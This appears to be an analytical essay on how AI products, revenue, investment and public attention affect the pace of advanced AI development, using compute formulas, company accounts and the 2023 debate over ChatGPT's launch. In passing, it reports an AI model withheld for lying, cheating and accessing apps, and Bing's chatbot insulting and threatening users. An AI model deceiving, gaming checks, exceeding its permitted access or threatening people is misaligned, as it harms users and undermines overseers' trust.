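# Whether commercial AI adoption and public attention speed up or slow the development of advanced AI

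## What the question asks and how AI progress is produced

Artificial intelligence has been a mass-market product as well as a field of research since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People disagree about how this popularity affects the development of advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. Some expect commercial success to speed it up, while others expect the work of serving the public, and the public's worries about AI, to slow it down.

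ChatGPT's early growth illustrates the disagreement. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot had a million users within five days. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) cited an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, with about 13 million people using it on an average day. Growth like this could speed up the development of advanced AI by attracting revenue, investors and rivals. It could also slow development, because serving users takes up chips and engineers, and because people who have seen what AI can do may ask for caution. Both effects can occur at once, so the dispute is mostly about their size.

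Specialists disagree about how much AI development depends on commercial products. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that AI will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can develop. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought companies might get most of the way to advanced AI through simulations and internal use, and were putting into products "just enough to keep investors excited for the next round". Narayanan accepted that this was the strategy but thought companies had been forced to put much more effort into products than they had hoped. On his view, customers supply experience that research needs, whereas on Cotra's they mainly supply money, which a patient investor could provide instead.

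### Use, investment and attention

Customer use, investment and public attention all grew after 2022, but they affect AI development differently. Customer use brings in revenue and takes up chips. Investment can pay for chips on expectations alone, before customers do. Public attention (press coverage, hearings, election campaigns) uses no chips and affects development by influencing rivals, recruits and governments.

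The pace of AI is how fast the capability of the best models rises, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. It can differ from the pace of releases, as it did at OpenAI in autumn 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September and two more models later that month. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Customers did not get that model, but it already existed, and Gangwar writes that it was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. A company that cancels a launch can keep training models and use what it learned from the cancelled one. The cancellation may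 slow research somewhat if staff turn to fixing the faults, but by much less than the gap in releases would suggest.

The research group Epoch AI tracks AI capability with an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. As of September 2026, the best score on the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Models without that ability improved by about 6 points a year. The index covers only released models, so a company that holds back its best work appears to be progressing more slowly than it is.

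Safety effort should be considered separately from the pace of AI progress, because it can rise or fall independently. If a company always uses 5 percent of its chips for safety, doubling its chips doubles both its safety work and its capability work. More customers could therefore lead to faster progress and more safety research in the same year.

### What goes into progress

AI progress needs compute, ideas, skilled people and data. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, test and run AI models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides research compute into three uses: the large final training runs that produce a model, the experiments that test methods beforehand, and running finished models as research assistants. Experiments take a surprisingly large share. One estimate the paper cites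 puts final training runs at only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

Better ideas improve efficiency by letting developers reach the same capability with less computation. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on one basic measure fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. People find these methods and build the systems around them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies are growing two- to threefold a year. Data includes text, code, human ratings and records of models attempting tasks.

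The effects of these inputs are hard to separate. Improvements in method often help only at large scale, so some of the progress that people credit to ideas comes from chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. If that is right, spending more on chips also increases the gains from better methods.

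The need for chips also grows with the size of the models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the possibility that research progress depends on the number of experiments run near the scale of the best current model. In that case, a company with ten times as many research chips, whose largest training run has also grown tenfold, can run no more of these experiments than before, though it could compensate by learning more from smaller ones. It is unknown how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, and Cunningham and colleagues call the existing attempt to measure this inconclusive. Some models of AI progress assume an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for instance, explicitly assumes that experimental compute is the only input to new methods.

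### The three uses of compute

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, can put its compute to three uses.

- Serving customers means running finished models for paying or free users. Policy papers often call it external inference.
- Capability research makes models more capable, and includes experiments, data generation and training runs.
- Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm without making them much more capable.

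A chip can't be used to serve a customer and run an experiment at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) builds a model of AI development on this constraint. It assumes a starting split of 45 percent of compute for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety, though real companies differ from this split and from one another.

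The different kinds of AI work overlap. In its policy proposals *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects most research to mix safety and capability work, which a regulator would struggle to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains a model toward the answers people prefer, and it made chatbots follow instructions well enough to sell. Serving customers can also contribute to research, since a company may train new models on records of its users' requests.

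### A formula for the pace

Gan links compute to progress with a formula that a reader can work by hand:

pace = research productivity × (research share × total compute)^ε

- Pace is the capability gained per month. Gan's scale starts at an "Automated Coder", AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends at AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The endpoint is a higher bar than advanced AI.
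- Total compute is everything the company has installed.
- Research share is the fraction of it that goes to capability research. Multiplying the two gives research compute.
- Research productivity is how much progress a given amount of research compute yields. It rises as models improve, because better models help with the research. In Gan's scenario it grows tenfold between the two milestones.
- ε (epsilon) is an elasticity: the percentage by which the pace rises when research compute rises by 1 percent and nothing else changes.

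Gan sets ε at 1/2, so the pace follows the square root of research compute. Halving research compute then cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was, not to half, and doubling the pace takes four times the compute. A value below one is plausible, since a company runs its most promising experiments first and extra chips go to weaker ones. But the 1/2 is an assumption of the model, not a measurement. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) use it too, which makes the papers consistent with one another and adds no evidence for the number. Other values change the answer a good deal:

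| Research compute becomes | Pace if ε = 0.3 | Pace if ε = 0.5 | Pace if ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| half as large | 81% | 71% | 50% |
| twice as large | 123% | 141% | 200% |
| four times as large | 152% | 200% | 400% |

The part inside the brackets matters most for the commercial question. Serving customers lowers the share of compute used for research, but it may also raise total compute. Suppose a company uses half its chips to serve customers instead of none. If the revenue lets it own twice as many chips as it otherwise would, its research compute is unchanged. If it owns four times as many, its research compute doubles and, with ε at 1/2, the pace of research rises by 41 percent. For any positive ε, whether customers speed up or slow down research depends on which of the two, research share or total compute, changes by the larger factor.

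Gan's model can't show which factor changes more, because it assumes that total compute grows at a fixed rate whatever customers do. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better models earn more revenue and revenue buys more compute, and they think it already operates within individual companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a company with money could still get more compute by taking a larger share of the existing supply. The formula also has no separate term for people or data, although a company that moved its best researchers onto products would slow down even if all its research chips kept running.

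AI might soon raise research productivity enough to drive its own progress, which would make customers' money irrelevant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company already delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate, very tentatively, that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising. While it stays below 15 percent, continued acceleration needs a growing supply of chips and staff, so it matters who pays for them.

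Some policy proposals use the same arithmetic to pace AI development, which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability is developed. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70 percent of compute on outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. It assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research. The combined 10 percent is a fifth of Gan's starting research share of 50 percent, so with ε at 1/2 the pace falls to about 45 percent of its starting rate. IFP, a Washington think tank, defines pacing to include moving compute and talent from risky automated research to serving customers and building applications. In both proposals, serving customers slows progress only because a rule or an incentive holds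 the research share down while revenue comes in.

### Faster than what?

The counterfactual effect of a product, or of public attention, is the difference between how fast AI developed and how fast it would have developed without it. Research can speed up every year and still be slower than it would have been with no customers to serve. If a rival would have launched a similar chatbot six months later, the first launch's effect is little more than that of having such a chatbot six months earlier.

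A before-and-after comparison does not measure this difference. Epoch AI's index began rising faster with reasoning models, almost two years after ChatGPT. Commercial money may have paid for that advance, or researchers may have been about to make it anyway, and the curve looks the same in both cases. The comparison is easy in a model because the modeller can simulate both histories. In Gan's model, the reference company takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to the endpoint. With half the research share, it takes 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower company has more chips when it reaches each later stage.

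Delay can also make later progress faster by creating an overhang, which is unused potential such as idle chips or unapplied ideas. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts twelve months late can pass through the same stages at the same speed with an eighth of its chips devoted to research, while a company that starts on time needs half. This holds only if chips keep arriving during the delay. If customer demand for an AI product is the reason chips are built, a world without that product would have had a smaller overhang.

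AI's popularity could speed up its development in some ways and slow it in others. Sales and investment should speed up research by paying for chips and staff, and ChatGPT's launch may have made that money arrive sooner. Feedback from products should also speed up research. A visible success should attract competitors, which speeds up capability gains and leaves less time for safety. Serving customers should slow research where it uses chips and engineers that research would have used. A narrow focus on chatbots should also slow research if people try fewer ideas, as should secrecy about methods if people share fewer. Selling to the public should make companies more careful, though this has a clearer effect on releases and safety effort than on the pace of development. Public attention could lead governments to slow AI development or speed it up.

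## How sales and investment pay for more research

If AI products speed up research, they do so mainly by increasing the total compute developers can afford. Customers pay for a product, investors add more money because of that revenue, developers spend the money on chips, and researchers use some of the chips for experiments. Several of these steps can fail. Company accounts that became public in 2026 help show how reliably each step leads to the next.

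### From users to revenue

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing. TechSpot reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers. In December 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Although few users pay, OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts that Fortune (2026) described.

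Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sells mainly to businesses. InterCapital puts its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at roughly $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a company filing that reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That was about 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue for the quarter. The size of a chatbot's audience is therefore a poor guide to how much research its developer can pay for.

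Revenue can stall even when usage grows, because rivals cut prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price reductions and discounts between the second and third quarters. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some business customers have also cut back on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because of its cost.

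Sales also depend on the latest model. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026. It then stayed at about $50 billion a year through October and November, a fifth below target (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Insiders mostly blamed the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2, but OpenAI didn't release it until November 17, so its reception can't explain the flat revenue before then.

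### Who pays for the research

Money for research can come from AI customers, investors, or the profits of a company's other businesses. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic relied mostly on investors.

Anthropic had almost no revenue at the start of 2024, but Amazon had already begun investing in it. Those investments reached $8 billion by the end of 2025, according to Amazon filings cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had more customers, but TechSpot reports that it spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, over twice its revenue. Its cost of revenue, the expense of serving those customers, was about $2.6 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which first reported the accounts. The remaining revenue, about $1.1 billion, could have covered at most a seventh of the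 research and development spending.

Customers have since paid for a larger share of OpenAI's research, though still a minority. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) puts OpenAI's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) at 42 percent in 2025. That left about $5.5 billion, or 29 percent of the $19.18 billion OpenAI spent on research and development that year. In the first quarter of 2026, the company had $2.2 billion left, or 26 percent of its $8.6 billion in research spending.

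Anthropic's finances changed much more. It made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it nearly broke even. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for those six months, of which $8.9 billion went to compute and infrastructure. The table compares the two companies, with operating costs calculated from revenue and losses where the reports omit them.

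| Company and period | Revenue ($bn) | Operating costs ($bn) | Operating loss ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 8.8 | $0.30 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 | 20.9 | $0.38 |
| OpenAI, third quarter 2026 | about 10 | about 23.5 | 13.5 | $0.43 |
| Anthropic, first half 2026 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 0.7 | $0.96 |
| Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 0.6 | $0.97 |

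Anthropic's third-quarter costs include $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Sacra reports that the company's operations generated a net $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a net outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue now roughly covers the cost of its current research, while OpenAI still needs investors to fund most of its research.

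However, investment depends partly on sales. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when its annualised revenue was $47 billion. PitchBook (2026) calculates that revenue would have to reach $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, seven to ten times as much, to justify this valuation. Part of that expectation is based on past sales growth and part presumably on AI becoming much more capable, but no account separates the two.

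When OpenAI's sales stalled in late 2026, it cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and it had raised only about $11 billion by November 6, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its public offering that same month, so investors seem to have kept their hopes for much stronger AI but moved their money towards the company with growing sales. In 2023, a few patient backers could pay for a frontier developer with little revenue. That is harder now that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in a year.

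Anthropic's offering also shows that investors can supply money much faster than customers can. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth $58 billion to $64 billion. The offering finally raised $81 billion, more than twice the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year. But public shareholders may want different results from research. Forrester expects Anthropic to put the cost efficiency of Claude Code ahead of new capability in the near term.

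Older businesses, such as advertising and cloud computing, give the large technology companies a third source of money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) gives their plans for 2026 as about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together, that is about 80 percent more than in 2025. Much of this money pays for computers that the companies rent to others or use to recommend posts and advertisements, so they spend far less than this on frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that such investment now takes most of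 the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. Those companies can't keep raising it this fast from profits alone.

### From capital to chips

So far, more money has brought more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI processor) at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

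But factories and power stations take time to build, and when supply is short, some of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more compute. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic paid $5.0 billion in the third quarter for compute on short-term contracts, which it says costs "significantly more" than compute on long-term ones. Its revenue for each dollar of compute and infrastructure spending fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in one quarter.

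A developer can also get chips from a rival. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100 equivalents that belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. This moved compute from xAI to Anthropic without increasing the total. A deal like this speeds up AI development overall only if the new user does more with the chips than the old one would have.

Transfers of this kind can continue for a few years. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80 percent of the total. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry adds compute. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its yearly investment from a base of around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would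 be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Many of the companies that sell compute also invest in the developers that buy it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic with compute, own part of it, use its models and compete with it. OpenAI paid about half of its 2025 costs to Microsoft, one of its largest investors. Such arrangements let a developer use chips before revenue from its customers can cover their cost, but trouble at one company can also spread quickly to others. Broadcom, a chip company, has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt used to finance a set of Google chips that Anthropic leases, so it could lose money if Anthropic stopped paying.

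### From chips to faster research

Developers use some of their chips to serve customers, so research gets only part of any increase in compute. How much that part speeds up progress depends on whether progress needs a large amount of compute or a growing amount.

In Gan's formula it needs a large amount. If research compute stopped growing, AI would keep improving at the same speed, or faster as better models helped with the research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reaches a different result. It measures progress by AI's time horizon, the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The argument starts from two assumptions:

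- time horizon = F(efficiency × training compute)
- yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

Here F is some function that turns effective compute into capability, and efficiency is how much researchers get out of each unit of training compute. β, which is above zero, describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ describes how strongly extra experiments help. If experimental compute stays constant, efficiency still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year, so experimental compute has to keep growing to keep that percentage steady.

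Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Given this steady growth, if experiments and training each keep a fixed share of research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

A correlation between two trends doesn't prove this, so the researchers also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same methods and differ mainly in training compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon accounted for about 91 percent of the variation within the families. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because they compared only two families and the largest models gained somewhat less than the slope predicts.

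More recent data fit the theory less well. The time horizon doubled every seven months over the period the researchers studied. METR, which measures it, reported in November 2026 that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, on a task set that now includes harder tasks. Yet Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, much as OpenAI's had in the previous two years. If both figures are right, something besides growth in compute has sped up progress, perhaps better methods or help from AI itself.

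### Evidence from other industries

The accounts show research spending rising with sales, but that doesn't prove sales caused the research, because better research also leads to better products, which sell more. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), the economists Acemoglu and Linn found a way to separate these two effects for medicines.

They first worked out how the use of each category of drug varies with age, and held that pattern fixed. They then calculated how each category's potential market changed as the size and income of American age groups changed. As the baby boomers aged, the market shrank for drugs used mostly by young people and grew for drugs used by the middle-aged. Scientific progress didn't cause these changes, so any matching change in the number of new drugs was probably a response to market size.

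When the potential market for a drug category grew by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs that reached the US market rose by about 4 percent. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the country, the increase was 4 to 6 percent. These figures overstate the effect of sales, because other data suggested that actual sales also rose by about 4 percent when the potential market grew by 1 percent. The results are therefore consistent with a category getting about twice as many new drugs when its sales double. Companies also seemed to begin research 10 to 20 years before the market grew.

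Acemoglu and Linn cite similar findings on vaccines by the economist Amy Finkelstein. She studied three American policy changes that made certain vaccines more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. Companies responded by running more clinical trials of vaccines for the diseases those policies targeted.

The general finding probably carries over to AI. Like drug companies, OpenAI and Anthropic spent on research well before the sales arrived. The size of the effect is less certain to carry over, partly because the study compares categories of drugs. Some of the extra research may have come from companies moving scientists out of shrinking categories. This matters less for AI, because its development speeds up whether the chips and engineers are new or come from other industries.

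A more important difference is that the study counts new drugs without measuring how good they are, and Acemoglu and Linn note that the additional drugs may be less effective. Gan's formula allows for similar diminishing returns in AI, so doubling the market would probably make development less than twice as fast.

The changes in market size were also gradual and predictable decades ahead, while Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. No one knows whether research can keep up with demand that grows this fast. Finally, patents protect a new drug for years, while a rival may match a new AI model within months. Such rapid competition could weaken companies' incentive to invest, or force them to invest more to keep their customers.

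### Long commitments and short contracts

Developers commit to chip purchases years ahead so that the chips arrive in time. Anthropic's November filing listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due by the end of September 2027, a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045.

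The first year's payments alone slightly exceed what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, about $68 billion. They then average about $116 billion a year over the next three and a quarter years. The company therefore needs its sales to keep growing quickly, and it warns investors in its filing that sales may not grow at all.

In June 2026 Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales, little more than 1 percent of its later compute commitments. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they commit to fixed minimum spending over several years.

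OpenAI has made similar promises with weaker finances. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion through 2030, fifteen times the company's current annualised revenue.

Some of these commitments are less firm than the totals suggest. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to rent data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but under the terms first disclosed, either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could cancel to save money if demand fell, and SpaceX could cancel to use the chips for its own models.

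### What a fall in demand or a crash would do

A fall in demand could speed up research at first, because the developer would still have to pay for its chips and could give the idle ones to researchers. Suppose a company splits its compute equally between customers and research, and customer use falls by a fifth. Moving the idle chips to research would raise research compute by 20 percent and, with ε at 1/2, raise the pace by about 10 percent.

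The company could keep this up only while it had money. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the commitments due over the following year. It has since added the proceeds of its offering. OpenAI would have to cut spending much sooner, because it already depends on new investment.

If investment across the industry fell, the effect would be gradual, because the industry would still have the chips it had already bought. Epoch AI notes that even with flat spending, the stock of compute would keep growing for years. The stock tripled in 2025, so for every unit of compute at the start of the year, the industry added 2. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so the same spending would add 2.6 units the following year, and half the spending would add 1.3.

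The table gives both theories' results for the following year, assuming that researchers keep the same share of all chips, no chips wear out and research productivity doesn't change.

| Spending in the following year | Compute stock grows to | Pace in Gan's formula at the end of the year | Growth rate of time horizon, if proportional to compute growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enough to triple the stock again | 300% | 173% of before | 100% of before |
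| Same as in 2025 | 187% | 137% of before | 57% of before |
| Half of 2025 | 143% | 120% of before | 33% of before |
| None | 100% | 100% of before | falls towards zero |

The two theories differ on whether a crash would slow progress or only stop it from speeding up. The answer depends on whether AI's help with research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it does, research could continue well on the chips companies already have, and a crash would matter much less than it would have in 2023.

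The closest published estimate is for a slowdown in spending, not a crash. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, AI can do tasks that take a person a month, at 50 percent reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. The forecast dates are outdated because time horizons have grown faster than the old trend, and faster progress before 2028 would also shorten the delays. The estimate also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute.

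A crash would affect some developers more than others. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and earn most of their money outside AI, so they could continue research while companies that rely on investors cut back. Survivors could rent failed companies' chips cheaply, which would reduce the loss of progress and might put more compute in the hands of the strongest research teams.

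Falls in share prices have so far had mixed effects. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI chips, fell more than 30 percent in October 2026 as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue. Anthropic still completed its offering the next month. In December, news of OpenAI's weak sales set off a fall in Asian technology shares, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised* (2026). If chip and data-centre companies have to pay more to raise money, they will build less for every developer, including those whose sales are still growing.

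## How much ChatGPT's launch moved the date

ChatGPT attracted customers and investors, but another product might have attracted them a few months later. How far the launch moved the date of advanced AI depends on how much of the later spending would have happened without it. In early 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to estimate the effect, and their figures ranged from one to sixteen weeks.

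### The 2023 dispute

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 to make AI safer. After OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, some people who worried about AI risk argued that this work had sped up a dangerous technology. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that developers could have made chatbots nearly as useful by training them to imitate good answers, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

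Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. Habryka thought ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research by raising OpenAI's value and setting Google and Microsoft racing, and attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). GPT-3, the model behind OpenAI's earlier products, had been available since 2020 without leading to anything like ChatGPT, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had built the systems needed for RLHF.

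Christiano at first called the $10 billion unreasonable, but it turned out that Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Against that total, $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano accepted. He then guessed how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive:

- one to two weeks, if total investment rose by 2 to 5 percent
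- less than a week, if the rise lasted only a year
- one to four weeks for the ChatGPT launch, all things considered.

Habryka's own estimate was that the launch moved the date by 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka counted each extra dollar of investment three to five times, because it would go more directly to AGI than most AI investment does. Habryka also saw a small chance that the launch had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and expected the first new investment to attract more.

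Another commenter thought the investment total was far too high, because four large technology companies spending $50 billion each on AI in 2023 would each have needed about 55,000 people to work on it. The commenter guessed that all the major companies together had spent $50 billion, which would make the same $10 billion a 20 percent increase.

The physicist Michael Nielsen made the broader criticism that work that makes AI behave well also makes it more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He argued that if ChatGPT had turned abusive, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016, newspapers would still be writing very little about AI.

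### Whether another product would have had the same effect

Christiano thought ChatGPT drew attention because AI had become much better than people realised. They would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

How easily another company could have replaced ChatGPT depends on why people liked it. If RLHF was essential, few companies could have built a substitute, but if people mainly wanted a free and simple chat page, many could have. Two models that OpenAI offered to developers give a rough idea of how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and used RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT. Christiano considered the difference between them modest. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days noticed a bigger improvement when text-davinci-002 arrived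 than when text-davinci-003 did. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so the difference between the models may not be due to RLHF alone.

Habryka replied that RLHF mattered most for preventing bad answers, which had ruined earlier chatbots. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, reportedly trained without RLHF, seemed to confirm this in February 2023 when it insulted and threatened users. Others in the discussion blamed careless training, because the chatbot also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

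Christiano has the stronger argument about RLHF, because several companies could probably have built a good chatbot in 2023 even without it. But they also had to decide to release one, and Google had kept its own from the general public.

### Reworking the estimate

Companies have since invested far more than either of them was discussing. The capital investment of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totals about $1.15 trillion for 2025 and 2026. A one-time increase of $10 billion would be less than 1 percent of that, so the launch had a large effect only if it raised spending by a percentage that persisted as spending grew.

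Gan's formula, in which the pace depends on research compute raised to the power ε, can turn such a percentage into a change of date. Suppose that research compute has grown fourfold a year since the launch, as OpenAI's total compute did in 2024 and 2025, and that a fixed share of it would not exist without ChatGPT. Then

effective research without the launch = effective research with the launch × (1 − share)^ε

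Effective research here means (research compute)^ε, summed over the four years since November 2022. The last step is to find the earlier date by which developers had actually done that smaller amount of research. The launch has moved AI forward by the time between that date and now.

If the share is 10 percent and ε is 1/2, developers would have done about 5 percent less effective research without the launch, since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95. They passed that level a little under four weeks ago, so the launch put AI ahead by that much. The result is the same whether research gets harder as models improve or easier because AI helps with it, since developers go through the same stages with or without the launch and need the same effective research to reach each one.

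| Share of research compute credited to the launch | Same share of the four companies' 2025–26 investment | Weeks gained if ε = 0.3 | Weeks gained if ε = 0.5 | Weeks gained if ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $23 billion | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 5% | $58 billion | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10% | $115 billion | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 25% | $288 billion | 8.7 | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 50% | $575 billion | 20.6 | 24.1 | 25.9 |

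The dollar amounts only give a sense of scale, since much of this investment is not for frontier AI.

The first two rows are close to Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks for an increase of 2 to 5 percent. The results depend much more on the share credited to the launch than on ε. Raising the share from 2 to 50 percent multiplies them by more than 30, while raising ε from 0.3 to 1 adds only about a quarter to any result. With ε at 1/2, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for the whole launch corresponds to a share of 3 to 11 percent, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks to a share of 20 to 37 percent.

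Even a large share of compute moves the date of advanced AI by only a few months, because compute has been growing so fast. At fourfold growth a year, a company that lost a quarter of its chips would make up the loss within 11 weeks.

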